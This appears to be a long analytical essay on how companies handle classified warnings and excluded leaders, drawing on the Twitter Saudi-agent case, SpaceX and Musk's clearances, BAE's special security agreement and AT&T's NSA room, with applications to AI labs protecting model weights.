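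The case for a tear line is strongest when the step is expensive. The directive on tear lines has two labels for the source of an unevaluated domestic threat report: "potentially credible" when the agency has a basis for believing the source, and "undetermined" when it has too little information. Suppose that half of the correct warnings come with the first label, against one in 20 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the second label comes with a fifth of the correct warnings and three fifths of the wrong ones. (The rest have no label.)

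| What the CEO receives | Chance that the engineer is an agent | Expected cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| A name only | 7.4% | $37 million |
| A name and "undetermined" | 2.6% | $13 million |
| A name and "potentially credible" | 44.5% | $222 million |

With either label, she should move the engineer. If that removes nine tenths of the danger for $2 million, the remaining expected loss under "potentially credible" is about $22 million, which does not justify a $100 million halt. The halt seems to pay for itself under that label only when compared with doing nothing.

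A halt would be justified if she learned from the tear line about a problem that reassigning the engineer couldn't fix. He might have an accomplice whom the agency hasn't identified, or have left a hidden way into the cluster. One more sentence about the method of theft could therefore help the company more than a better label for the source.

The 1% error rate is the least reliable number in the example. An informant who reads a name in a foreign service's own files may be wrong far less often, and if the rate were 0.1%, a name alone would mean a 44.5% chance that the person is guilty. A program that screens thousands of employees for suspicious foreign contacts could easily have an error rate above 1%. The CEO usually won't know which kind of warning she has. The calculation also gives no weight to the engineer's interests, although more than nine in ten of the people named in the basic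 case are innocent.

### Twitter and the Saudi agent, 2015

The best-documented case of this kind happened at Twitter. Late in 2015, US officials told the company that one of its engineers, Ali Alzabarah, was working for Saudi Arabia.

Most of the facts come from *Criminal Complaint*, a 2019 affidavit by FBI agent Letitia Wu. Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen whose job was to keep the site running, which gave him no reason to open users' accounts. According to Wu, between 21 May and 18 November 2015 he looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users without authorization, while in frequent phone contact with a Saudi official or the official's go-between. One target was a prominent critic of the royal family. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and the internet addresses people logged in from, which can reveal where someone is. He has never stood trial, so these remain allegations.

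Hope and Scheck (2020), two journalists, describe the warning in an excerpt from their book *Blood and Oil*. Alzabarah spoke to his Saudi contact on an open telephone line, and US intelligence agencies noticed. They were wary of using the intelligence in court because doing so could reveal whom they listen to abroad, but they passed it to the Justice Department. An FBI agent walked to Twitter's headquarters and told the company's lawyers that it had a mole. The agent asked them not to let Alzabarah know because the investigation was at an early stage.

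The New York Times gave a slightly different version in 2018. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saudis' Image Makers*, Western intelligence officials told Twitter executives that the Saudis were "grooming" Alzabarah to spy on dissidents. The longer passage in Mediaite's *Stunning NYT Report Reveals Saudi Troll Farm, Suspected Saudi 'Mole' at Twitter* adds that the officials said the Saudis had eventually persuaded him to look into several accounts. If the company heard only that, the warning badly understated the problem. Neither version mentions clearances, and the officials apparently just decided what they could tell Twitter and shared it.

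Twitter didn't do as the FBI had asked. By Hope and Scheck's account, its lawyers were suspicious of how much user data law enforcement wanted, and they confronted Alzabarah the next afternoon, 2 December. He admitted looking at accounts and said he had been curious. The company took his laptop, put him on leave and had him escorted out at about 4:30.

FBI agents were watching that evening. According to Wu's timeline, a friend picked Alzabarah up at 7:18 and drove him around the neighborhood while someone used the friend's phone to call the Saudi official. Shortly after midnight, the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles phoned Alzabarah and spoke with him for three minutes. At about seven in the morning, Alzabarah boarded a flight with his wife and daughter. He changed planes in Los Angeles after a layover of more than six hours and flew on to Saudi Arabia. Wu writes that he resigned by email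 on the way, but the Times reported that Twitter fired him.

Justice Department officials were furious because they thought Twitter had ruined their case, a person familiar with the discussions told Hope and Scheck. On that account, the company's haste does look like the main reason the suspect got away. But the FBI knew where he was that evening, and he was still in the United States the next afternoon. Wu doesn't explain why nobody stopped him. Perhaps the FBI didn't yet have evidence it could show a judge without exposing the intelligence behind it. If so, the need to protect the source also kept the FBI from arresting the suspect, and Twitter's silence would only have given the bureau more time.

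Twitter also had a fair reason to hurry, because the Saudi government might imprison some of its users, and each day of waiting could have exposed more of them. According to Wu, the last improper access was on 18 November, two weeks before the confrontation, but the lawyers may not have known that when they decided.

Twitter's third option was to withdraw old permissions in an internal tool from everyone who didn't need them, which Wu says it did after December 2015. Alzabarah could see the accounts through such permissions, which his work didn't require. Withdrawing them would have protected users without accusing anyone. He might have noticed and fled anyway, but a general clean-up is much less alarming than a meeting with the company's lawyers.

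Once Twitter had a name, it could also check its own records and see, without classified information, that an engineer had opened thousands of accounts for no business reason. The best use of a warning that leaders can't read is probably to help them decide where to look for their own evidence, which they can then discuss freely and defend in court. This would work less well on the engineer in the invented scene, because his job requires him to open the weights.

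Such records can mislead in both directions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Abouammo's Motion* (2021) describes a second case from Twitter. The company confronted another employee, an Irish citizen, about looking at user accounts, concluded that he'd had a legitimate reason and promoted him in 2016. The suspicion was false, and it didn't harm his career because Twitter could examine the evidence and hear his answer, which a company given only an instruction can't do.

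The same order concerned Ahmad Abouammo, a manager who had left Twitter earlier in 2015. The judge threw out the results of a 2016 search because the FBI's evidence at that point showed only "sporadic unremarkable communications". The Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty* reports that a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. The early evidence had therefore looked worse for the innocent employee with suspicious access records than for the man later convicted. Abouammo's case is not over. In June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed a ruling against him in *Abouammo v. United States*, on a question about where prosecutors may bring charges.

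Inside Twitter, hardly anyone learned what had happened. A former executive told BuzzFeed News (*How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*) that the general counsel had mentioned "this crazy thing" and added, "You can never talk about it." In February 2016, the company emailed Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, that a "bug" had let another account view his email address and phone number. Abdulaziz, who sued Twitter, told BuzzFeed News that this email was the closest the company ever came to telling him about Alzabarah.

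The courts have not been very receptive to such claims so far. *9th Circuit Denies Saudi Dissident Rehearing Over Hacked Twitter Account* (Mealey's, 2024) reports that a divided appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Saudi dissident's negligence claims against Twitter. In another suit, a man and his sister accused Twitter of belonging to a racketeering enterprise with the Saudi government, which had sentenced him to 20 years in prison (*Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed*, Fortune, 2023). Twitter's legal danger came from the people whose data it lost, but an AI company that acted on a secret warning would have to worry at least as much about legal action by the employee.

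### Recommendations without reasons

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, from July 2026, proposes a way to turn the bare instruction into a regular service. It responds to controls that the Commerce Department had imposed the month before. On 12 June, the department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and also cut off its own foreign employees' access. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

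The article mainly argues that AI companies can keep their foreign researchers by vetting people according to the harm they could do. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights would get scrutiny close to that of a clearance investigation, with continued checks afterwards.

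California law complicates the deeper checks. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer who hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the result. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

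Just Security suggests two remedies. Congress could narrowly override the state's procedures for defined sensitive jobs, or the government could help with the vetting. President Trump's June memorandum lists such help as a possible form of partnership. Agencies would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on whether to grant the person access.

The second remedy would let agencies consult files that no private investigator can see, while keeping the sources protected. The company would not have to store damaging allegations about its own staff. If the realistic alternative is a ban on foreign researchers, this remedy could also be fairer than what happens now, since most of them would presumably pass the vetting.

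People who don't pass would have little chance to challenge the result. The state law gives employees a copy of the investigator's report so that they can correct mistakes, such as confusion with someone of the same name. Under the proposal they would get no copy, and their employer couldn't correct the mistakes either because it would never have seen the reasons. Even a government contractor who is refused a clearance normally receives a statement of reasons, as far as secrecy permits, and a chance to reply. Just Security describes no equivalent for an engineer whose work isn't classified.

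Screening also makes false alarms a bigger problem than they are with a single tip. If a company with 5,000 employees asked for recommendations on all of them, and the invented rates from the example applied, the agencies would flag four of its five agents and about 50 innocent people. Most of those 50 would probably be foreign-born, because the vetting looks for foreign contacts. Limiting the vetting to the few dozen people who can move the weights would improve fairness more than any appeals process, and the article's graded approach is a step toward that.

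With a government recommendation on file, the company could show that it hadn't rejected an engineer out of prejudice. But federal law against job discrimination makes an exception for positions subject to a national security requirement under a statute or an executive order, and advice that a company is free to ignore may not count as a requirement. If the engineer sued over his national origin, the company might have to defend a decision whose grounds it had never known, and the agency holding the evidence might refuse to release it.

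Ignoring an agency's advice to keep an engineer away from a model would also be risky. If the engineer then stole the model, the recommendation would be key evidence in any lawsuit. Most general counsels would follow every negative recommendation for that reason alone, so the agencies would in practice decide who may work on the company's models. An agency would reveal little by adding a sentence on how confident it is and whether a lesser restriction would be enough. Without that sentence, the CEO can't tell whether the agency has a strong case or is only being cautious.

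## How do companies run when the CEO or parent board is shut out?

A CEO who can't read one warning may have a problem for a few weeks, but some companies have operated for years with a chief executive or foreign owner who isn't allowed to know what part of the business does. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded and runs, reportedly kept him out of certain rooms and meetings. His access now matters for an AI company as well, because SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, runs its American subsidiary under an agreement with the US government.

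### What Musk could not see in 2024

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Musk held a Top Secret clearance but, unlike about 400 SpaceX employees, lacked access to sensitive compartmented information. A smaller group could also work on special access programs, but he could not. Fox Business' summary of the Journal's article, *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*, reports that Musk could not enter company facilities where employees did classified work and often did not know what classified cargo his rockets were carrying. He also lacked some information about Starshield, the company's spy satellite program.

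The CEOs of most of SpaceX's competitors, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and their joint launch company, did have compartmented access, according to the Journal's sources.

To get the same access, Musk would have had to answer questions about his contacts with foreign officials and his drug use. SpaceX's lawyers studied the risks after the Journal reported in June 2023 that he used ketamine, and advised the company's leaders not to apply. They feared that officials would refuse him and might revoke his existing clearance. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Denied Access to SpaceX's Biggest Government Secrets Over Drugs* adds that a refusal could have forced SpaceX to add layers of security and ask the government for waivers. Musk has said he has a prescription for ketamine. His lawyer told the Journal that its reporting contained "false facts" but did not specify them.

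The advice not to apply for more access made sense for the company. Facility clearances go no higher than Top Secret, so Musk's existing clearance was enough for him to serve as the senior management official that every cleared company must have. Applying for more access put that clearance at risk. It had taken years to get because Musk had smoked cannabis on a podcast in 2018, Dodds reports in *Elon Musk's drug use and Putin ties has stopped SpaceX*. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk and SpaceX Face Federal Reviews After Violations of Security Reporting* (2024), officials also worried about his business interests in China, and the vetting took more than twice as long as average.

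The Times also reported that around August 2023 the Air Force had refused Musk access to special access programs, which someone had evidently requested. The refusal may have made the lawyers more cautious about intelligence compartments, but the order of events is unclear.

A Pentagon official told the Times that the reasons for refusing Musk access included his extensive contacts with foreign officials, a "lack of explanation" for some of those contacts, and his foreign investments. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, declined to discuss Musk but said that a refusal doesn't necessarily mean someone is a security risk, because these programs admit people strictly by need-to-know. That is true in general, but the reasons the official gave concerned Musk himself, not whether he needed the information.

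### Who ran the classified work instead

Press accounts do not name a cleared deputy who ran SpaceX's secret work on Musk's behalf. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, runs its daily operations and is the obvious candidate, but those accounts do not cover her access. SpaceX had about 400 employees in the compartments, so it had clearly delegated the work, but it is less clear whether any one of them had final authority over it.

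The Times connects one senior figure with security, Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired four-star Air Force general and one of Musk's top lieutenants. Until shortly before December 2024, he oversaw the team that reports to the government on SpaceX's cleared employees, including Musk. That is a compliance job, and we can't tell from it who made decisions about satellites.

Part 117 does not fit this situation well. It requires the senior management official to stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations, which is hard for a CEO who is not allowed to enter some of the facilities. Perhaps another executive held the post, or DCSA accepted that the duty does not extend into compartments. A formal exclusion resolution would not have suited Musk either, because he controlled the company. The waivers the lawyers discussed may have been meant for this problem.

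In practice, SpaceX seems to have relied on its staff to keep Musk out of the most sensitive discussions. Its executives assured the Defense Department that he did not take part in them, but one official told the Times that Pentagon officials remained concerned he had joined some. An arrangement like this works only if employees are willing to exclude a boss who can fire them.

### The complaints about reporting

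A person with a high-level clearance has to keep telling the government about foreign travel, foreign contacts and drug use, including prescribed drugs. The government uses these reports to decide whether the person should keep the clearance. The Air Force pays SpaceX to employ special staff who make sure that cleared employees report these things.

People with knowledge of SpaceX told The New York Times that since at least 2021 Musk and his team had not reported details of his itineraries and of some meetings with foreign leaders. When employees asked whether to report things Musk had posted on his social network, senior managers sometimes told them not to, often without giving a reason. In 2024 SpaceX hired Daniel Collins, a former Defense Department official, to help run the reporting team. The Times's sources said that under him some executives attended classified meetings without the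 proper clearance.

Several employees complained to the Defense Department's inspector general and other agencies. The Times reported at least three federal reviews, by the inspector general, the Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence and security office. The last two followed questions from Senator Jeanne Shaheen and another lawmaker. Some of the employees who complained lost their jobs. On 2 November 2024 Cody Miller, an Army veteran who worked on clearances at SpaceX, emailed senior executives that the company had a "let's push it till we are caught mentality". The personnel department called him the same day and pressed him to leave, and he agreed to resign.

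Most of this comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances. The Times also saw internal documents, including Miller's email. Musk responded that "deep state traitors" were using the press against him. When the article was published, no federal agency had accused him of revealing classified material, and no outcome of the reviews appears to be public.

Even so, the reports suggest a weakness that would also exist under a more careful CEO, since the people who had to report on Musk worked for one of his lieutenants. Government staff may not have been much freer. Two defense officials said Pentagon leaders had told people to avoid the subject so that Musk, who was about to help cut federal budgets, would not target them.

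### What has changed since 2025

Musk's access has probably grown. In late 2024, according to the Journal, SpaceX was looking for a secure site where he and the staff of President Trump's cost-cutting project could read classified material. A president can give anyone access, even if the agencies object. In February 2025, Musk posted that he had "clearances that themselves are classified" (Marcus, *Judge forces Trump administration to tell what security clearance Musk had*). This is possible because the government keeps the existence of some special access programs secret. That secrecy also means the Journal's sources in 2024 might not have known about everything he could see.

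The New York Times sued the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for a list of Elon Musk's security clearances. In October 2025, Judge Denise Cote ordered the agency to release it. According to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence & Sec. Agency* (2025), she found that Musk had already spoken publicly about his clearance, drug use and foreign contacts, and that the public has an interest in whether the head of SpaceX holds the right clearances.

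In March 2026 the judge partly reversed herself and let the government black out two entries on national security grounds, according to the Justice Department's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026). Musk has boasted about his Top Secret clearance, so the government would have no need to hide that, and the ruling fits his claim to have something more. The ruling doesn't show when he got it or whether it covers any of SpaceX's programs.

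Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* that in October 2026 the Pentagon gave Musk a role in shaping the country's future weapons. It would be odd to seek this advice from someone who isn't allowed to know about the most advanced weapons already in development, so the 2024 gap in his access may have closed. If it did, a decision by the administration is a more likely explanation than the application his lawyers had feared, and a later administration could reverse that decision.

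### What the gap did to SpaceX's decisions

SpaceX does not seem to have lost business because of the limits on Musk's access. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch program in 2025. About a fifth of its revenue that year, roughly $3.7 billion, came from federal agencies, according to its *S-1/A* (June 2026), an amended prospectus for its public share offering.

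A rocket company may be relatively easy to run without knowing what its rockets carry. It has to know a satellite's weight, size and target orbit, but the customer can specify these without explaining what the satellite does. Musk could therefore make most engineering decisions about the rocket without knowing its cargo.

Musk would find it harder to choose between customers. In the prospectus, SpaceX warns investors that it may put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, because it wants to build computing infrastructure for AI in orbit. To make that choice, a CEO has to judge how much the government's missions matter, and he may know only the price of some of them. His cleared staff could tell him that a mission was important but not why. It is not publicly known whether Musk has ever faced such a choice or, if so, what he did.

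Investors would have had trouble spotting the issue. The prospectus warns that SpaceX could lose contracts if it or its employees can't keep their clearances, but that passage doesn't mention Musk. A different passage describes the company as highly dependent on him.

Under the terms of SpaceX's offering, Elon Musk was to serve as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, with a majority of the votes. Only holders of a special class of shares, most of which he owns, can remove him. If the government withdrew his clearance, the other directors could not replace him, and SpaceX would have an uncleared chief executive and chairman, although DCSA normally wants the holders of both posts cleared.

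### How a foreign owner gives up access

When the excluded person is a foreign owner, the government has a say in the arrangement. Under Part 117, a company is under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has ever used it, to decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on classified contracts. The company declares its foreign ties on a standard form. The government then considers factors including how sensitive the contracts are and whether the owner's country has a record of spying on the United States, and asks for an arrangement that matches the owner's power.

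| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | Who governs the US company |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Holds some shares but has no right to a board seat | The ordinary board, which formally denies the owner access |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but not effective control | The ordinary board, with one or more outside directors |
| Special security agreement | Owns or effectively controls the company | A board on which outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives |
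| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Owns or effectively controls the company | Cleared US citizens who exercise the owner's voting rights |

A special security agreement lets the owner keep a say in the business by appointing representatives to the US company's board. The owner must also accept outside directors, whom the government has to approve. These directors are cleared US citizens who live in the United States and have no previous ties to either company.

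The outside directors and the cleared executives on the board form a government security committee, which is responsible for keeping classified and export-controlled information away from the owner. The committee adopts a technology control plan for preventing foreign employees and visitors from seeing information they are not authorized to see. It also supervises contact with the owner, including visits, phone calls and email. The facility security officer advises the committee, and the company reports to the government every year on how well it has complied.

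Under a proxy agreement, the owner gives up much more. Cleared US citizens, called proxy holders, vote the owner's shares, sit on the board and run the company independently. The agreement can reserve a few major decisions for the owner, such as a merger, the sale of most of the company's assets or a bankruptcy filing. A voting trust works nearly the same way, except that legal title to the shares passes to the trustees. In both cases, the owner still gets the profits.

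An owner accepts a proxy agreement mainly because it lets the company compete for any classified contract. Under a special security agreement, which is looser, a company has traditionally needed a separate finding that its access to Top Secret or compartmented information serves the national interest. Congress has since waived that step for qualifying companies with owners in close allies such as Britain, which makes a special security agreement more attractive to those owners.

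### What BAE's board in London can see

BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary, works under a special security agreement between itself, its British parent and the US government. BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the outside directors as retired or former members of the US armed forces and intelligence community. They must put US national security first, and may pursue the interests of the subsidiary and its shareholders only when doing so does not conflict with national security.

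That order of duties is the most unusual part of the agreement. As the ultimate shareholder, the British parent pays directors who must put a foreign government's security ahead of its own interests. The parent is also tied to the British government, which holds a special share that keeps the company under British control. If London and Washington disagreed about a program, the outside directors would have to put US security first.

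The group's internal rules apply to every wholly owned business, but in the American subsidiary, the agreement and US national security take precedence over them.

The parent's board still sees a lot. Each year it reviews a five-year plan for the group and each of its businesses, which it uses to set budgets and monitor performance. It approves large bids and acquisitions. In 2025 it reviewed the purchase of Ball Aerospace, an American space company, including how customers' priorities were changing. Directors also visited sites in the United States, under the national security rules that apply there.

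The subsidiary's chief executive briefs the parent board about its American customers "to the extent allowed by national security considerations". The directors can hear that a customer is pleased or wants faster delivery. If the reason is a classified weakness in an enemy's radar, he has to leave it out, and the directors may not be able to tell that anything is missing.

The board partly makes up for this by checking procedures. Twice a year the heads of the group's businesses confirm in writing that they have followed its policies, and internal auditors may challenge their answers. A manager can state that a secret program has had every required review without describing the program. After reviewing the effectiveness of its controls for 2025, the board said it believed that they accorded with guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, the British regulator that publishes the corporate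 governance code. Such checks would catch a manager who skips reviews more easily than one who carries out all of them and draws the wrong conclusion about a secret technology. (What directors can do about a loss on a program they may not discuss is a separate problem.)

BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers*, a page for its suppliers, credits a "long history of successful compliance" for the subsidiary's place in some of the country's most sensitive programs. This is the company's own judgment. The government keeps renewing its trust in the subsidiary, which gives the claim some support. But a breach of the agreement could itself be classified, so the lack of public scandals is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be elsewhere.

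The parent has given the US government reason to distrust it. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to defraud the United States, partly by making false statements about its anti-corruption controls, and paid a $400 million criminal fine. The case was about payments and export licenses, not a leak of secrets from the subsidiary, but it is a good reason to have directors who do not depend on the owner's word.

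### Which one an AI company would resemble

BAE's arrangement gives decision-making power to people who are cleared to know the secrets involved. At SpaceX in 2024, as far as the public record shows, the CEO, Elon Musk, kept that power although he was not cleared to know some of the company's secrets. The difference would matter if the FBI warned each company about a spy among its engineers.

At BAE's American subsidiary, the facility security officer could take a classified warning to a cleared chief executive, who could remove the engineer the same day. The directors in London might later notice that a project was late, but they would have agreed in advance not to ask why. At SpaceX, if the warning was in a compartment, the cleared staff could act alone only as long as Musk did not object. If he did, they would be in the same position as the head of security in the invented scene, but with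 a CEO more powerful than most.

Foreign investment alone would not put an AI company in BAE's position. A foreign fund with a small stake and no board seat falls in the top row of the table, where a resolution would normally be enough. The resolution would keep classified information from the fund, but it would not resolve a founder's lack of clearance.

A founder's treatment depends partly on citizenship. Part 117 counts anyone who is not a US national as a foreign interest. If a Canadian founder controlled an AI company that wanted classified work, the government would probably demand a special security agreement or a proxy agreement, with outside directors and yearly reports. An American founder with equal control who could not get access to a compartment might face only an informal arrangement, such as SpaceX's reported practice of keeping Musk out of meetings. This difference is hard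 to justify by risk, because Pentagon officials cited Musk's foreign contacts and investments as grounds for refusing him access, and similar worries lead the government to restrict foreign owners.

Among today's AI developers, xAI is the obvious match for SpaceX because SpaceX owns it. Any other lab whose founder controls the votes and lacks the necessary access would be in a similar position. Labs with ordinary boards have an easier solution, since their directors could replace a CEO who can't be cleared.

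BAE's arrangement would transfer best to an American lab with a foreign parent if the American company employed the researchers and owned the computers and model weights. Its cleared directors could then protect the weights on their own authority. But if controls like those the Commerce Department briefly placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 became lasting, a foreign parent could own a model that its own engineers were not allowed to access.

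## What happened when phone and internet staff could not tell colleagues?

BAE's directors in London know that their American subsidiary does secret work and have agreed not to ask about it. Many employees of American phone and internet companies had no such agreement and did not know that colleagues were secretly helping the government. They learned of it when they found a locked door, read a newspaper or discovered a strange program on their own servers.

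### AT&T's secret room

In 2002, managers at AT&T in San Francisco emailed their technicians that the NSA was coming to interview one of them for a "special job", according to E-Commerce Times' *AT&T Tech Paints Stark Picture of NSA Telecom Spying*. Mark Klein, one of the technicians, later told Democracy Now! that the agency wanted the only man in the office who wasn't in the union. That man had an NSA clearance, and only he could work in a new room at 611 Folsom Street. Klein toured the building in January 2003 and saw the room nearly finished, with a workman apparently working on the door lock, according to a declaration quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. AT&T moved Klein to Folsom Street later that year.

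*AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, a statement Klein wrote in 2004, describes how the equipment worked. Fiber-optic cables carry data as light and leak no signal, so copying the traffic requires cutting into the cable. AT&T installed a cabinet of splitters, which divert part of the light. One beam continued to its destination, and the other went down a floor to Room 641A. The room measured about 24 by 48 feet and held perhaps a dozen cabinets of equipment, including a machine for analyzing internet traffic. In February 2003, AT&T ran its links to more than a dozen other networks through the splitters, so the room would also have received messages from people who weren't AT&T customers.

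Ordinary engineers therefore knew a lot. Klein had a 60-page wiring plan and a 44-page procedure for connecting the splitters, and he connected some of the cables himself. He knew the splitters weakened the signal and did nothing for customers. But he couldn't find out what the machines did with the copied traffic, who received it or what law allowed it. In 2004 he guessed the room belonged to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project for searching private records. At the end of 2005, after The New York Times revealed a surveillance program that President Bush had authorized, he concluded the spying was much bigger than he had thought.

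AT&T barred the union technicians from the room, and in practice one management-level technician worked there. Late in 2003, AT&T laid him off in a round of job cuts and gave the work to another technician. We don't know whether the people who chose him for the cut knew what he did. His ordinary managers presumably couldn't inspect his work unless they had the same clearance. If he had connected the wrong cable or looked up an ex-wife's email, nobody in the normal chain of command could have noticed. The NSA may have supervised him, but it had less reason than AT&T to worry about AT&T's network and customers.

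Nothing public shows that anyone misused the room. The best evidence that this kind of secrecy causes mistakes comes from the NSA. EFF's *Appellants' Excerpts of Record* (2019) includes a 2009 draft report by the agency's inspector general, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden vouched for in a court declaration. According to the draft, most of the agency's operations staff were not allowed to read the presidential authorization they worked under and had to ask the agency's lawyers what it permitted. An internal investigation found that this arrangement was a primary cause of two early violations of the authorization. In 2003 the NSA's director began sending managers letters that explained the authorization.

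According to the draft, which identifies the companies only by letters, NSA staff approached officials with Top Secret and compartmented access at three companies in October 2001, and all three companies agreed to help with the program. At two of them, groups of cleared employees compiled customers' call records into large files and sent the files to the agency hourly or daily.

Some top leaders also knew. One chief executive agreed in 2002 to provide call records to help protect the Winter Olympics, but his general counsel eventually decided against it. So in these companies, secrecy mainly separated a small cleared group, which sometimes included executives, from the managers and engineers around it.

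Even the executives who knew had trouble getting legal advice. The NSA's director needed White House approval to clear a company's outside lawyers. When one general counsel wanted an outside opinion in 2003, the agency decided that telling another person was too risky and dropped the company. Another company had nobody with the clearance to store the NSA's letters, so the agency kept them.

### How the lawsuits ended

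Klein, by then retired, took his documents to EFF in January 2006. Cohn, then EFF's legal director, recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that they gave EFF the evidence it needed to sue AT&T. When she told the Justice Department about the documents, one of its lawyers warned her that papers can be classified without being marked and that only the government could tell. If these were classified, it would be illegal for EFF to have them. Klein's own lawyers, in a brief published by EFF, wrote that AT&T had never told him to treat what he knew as classified.

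In 2008, Congress gave immunity to phone companies that had helped the government, which led a judge to dismiss *Hepting v. AT&T* in 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity provision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

In September 2008, AT&T customers sued the NSA itself in *Jewel v. NSA*, which lasted much longer. In February 2015, Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the customers' claim that copying internet traffic violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. In his order, *Shubert et al v. Bush et al* (2015), which covered two related cases, he found that Klein had no personal knowledge of who processed data in the room or why.

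The U.S. Department of Justice relied on that finding in its *Sur-Reply in Support of the Government Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2018). Klein's belief that the NSA controlled the room was based on what co-workers had told him and written to him, which the department's lawyers argued was hearsay. They also argued that Snowden couldn't authenticate the inspector general's draft, because he had neither written nor used it. In any case, they said, a trial on whether the customers had standing to sue would put national security at risk.

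White ruled for the government in April 2019 and also issued a classified order. An appeals court upheld the result in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Neither lawsuit produced a ruling on whether the room was lawful.

Klein was not allowed into the room, so he was a poor witness to what happened inside it. The technicians who could have testified from personal knowledge held clearances that required them to keep silent. An uncleared engineer at an AI company who found unexplained equipment beside a training cluster would have the same difficulty, because she could describe the cables but a court might refuse to hear her beliefs about their purpose.

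### The PRISM denials

On 6 June 2013, The Washington Post and The Guardian published slides that Snowden had leaked about PRISM, an NSA program. According to one slide, the agency collected data "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo. The next day, Google's chief executive, Larry Page, and Facebook's, Mark Zuckerberg, denied giving any government direct access to their servers and wrote that they had not heard of PRISM until the day before.

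The Times reported the same day that the companies were nonetheless cooperating. Infowarrior's *Tech Companies Concede to Surveillance Program*, a copy of the article on a mailing list, cites people familiar with the arrangements. They said that company lawyers reviewed each request under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law on spying inside the United States, and that Facebook had built a system for receiving the requests and sharing the data. They also said that the government did not have full access to the companies' servers or receive data automatically or in bulk. On that account, the denials were accurate but left out most of what readers wanted to know. *Tech Giants Lobby for Permission to Reveal Data on Government Surveillance Orders* (Suderman, 2013) called the denials carefully worded and said they left some wiggle room.

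The Times reported another explanation for the denials. A former senior official and a lawyer for a technology company said that employees who handled FISA requests could not discuss the details even with others at their company. Some of these employees had clearances. A chief executive might then deny something true in good faith because the employees who knew about it weren't allowed to tell him.

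This makes a sincere denial weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a company is part of some secret program. If it is, there is a 60% chance that nobody has told the chief executive, and one who knew would decline to comment. An honest denial then raises the chance that the company is not involved from 50% to only 62.5%. The denial would be conclusive only if the chief executive was certain to have known about any involvement.

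Claiming not to have heard of PRISM proves even less, because the name was the government's. Officials described PRISM as an internal government computer system, so a company's lawyers could have answered the government's requests for years without seeing the name.

Nobody has shown that the orders were kept from Page or Zuckerberg. They may have known about them and chosen their words with a lawyer's help. But the public couldn't tell whether their denials were well informed, and the employees who could have made a reliable denial weren't allowed to speak. This also hurt the companies, because people had good reason to doubt them even when they were telling the truth.

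Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn then asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that approves such surveillance, to let them disclose more about the orders they received. The government opposed them with a sworn statement from a senior FBI official, *Declaration of Andrew G. McCabe* (2013). The two sides reached an agreement in January 2014. IEEE Spectrum's *Internet Giants Disclose FISA Surveillance Requests For Customer Data* reports that companies could publish the number of FISA orders in bands of 1,000, after a six-month delay.

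These figures showed that the companies received secret orders and roughly how many, but not what any of the orders demanded. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published the clearest public description of PRISM in July 2014. Under the program, the government sends a company a "selector", such as an email address, and the company must hand over messages to and from that address. The description is consistent with the denials of direct access and confirms that the program was real.

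### A secret order and a classified fact

A court can order a company to keep a surveillance request secret, and an agency can classify information about the request. Either restriction may prevent an employee from discussing the request with a colleague, but the two apply to different people.

| | Secrecy under a surveillance order | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The company that receives the order, and the people it tells | Cleared people who have signed a nondisclosure agreement; some criminal laws also apply to others |
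| Who else in the company may know | Usually anyone whose help the company needs to comply, and its lawyers | People with a clearance and a need-to-know |
| Who decides that | Largely the company, within the terms of the order | The agency |
| Can an uncleared CEO be told? | Usually, if she has to decide how to comply | Only if the agency agrees |

The law behind the surveillance court's phone-record orders is an example of the first kind. It prohibited a company from disclosing an order except to the people needed to comply with it, the company's lawyers, and anyone else the FBI approved. A general counsel who received such an order could reasonably tell the chief executive about it if the chief executive had to decide whether to fight it.

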